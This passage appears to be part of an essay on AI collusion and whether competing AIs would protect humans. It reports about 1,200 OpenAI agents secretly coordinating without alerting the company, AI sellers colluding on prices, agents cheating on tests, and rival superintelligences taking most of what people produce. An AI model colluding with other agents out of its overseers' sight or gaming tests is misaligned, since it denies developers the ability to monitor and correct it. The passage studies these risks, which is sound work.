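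AIs can cooperate even when their developers don't intend it. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found one another and pooled their effort, and investigators found none that alerted the company, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. But agents from one developer are a poor test of how AIs with different goals would behave. The pricing experiments are a slightly better test because each seller pursues its own profit, and they suggest that differences in patience and information hinder collusion more than differences in model size or developer.

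Even if AIs with different goals oppose each other, humans may not benefit much. Rival superintelligences could compete for what people produce and still take most of it. An honest AI can protect people only if someone can act on its warning. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where Vaid showed it a cheat that the test had accepted. But in another study that Vaid cites, agents reported cheating to the rest of their group but had no means of stopping it.
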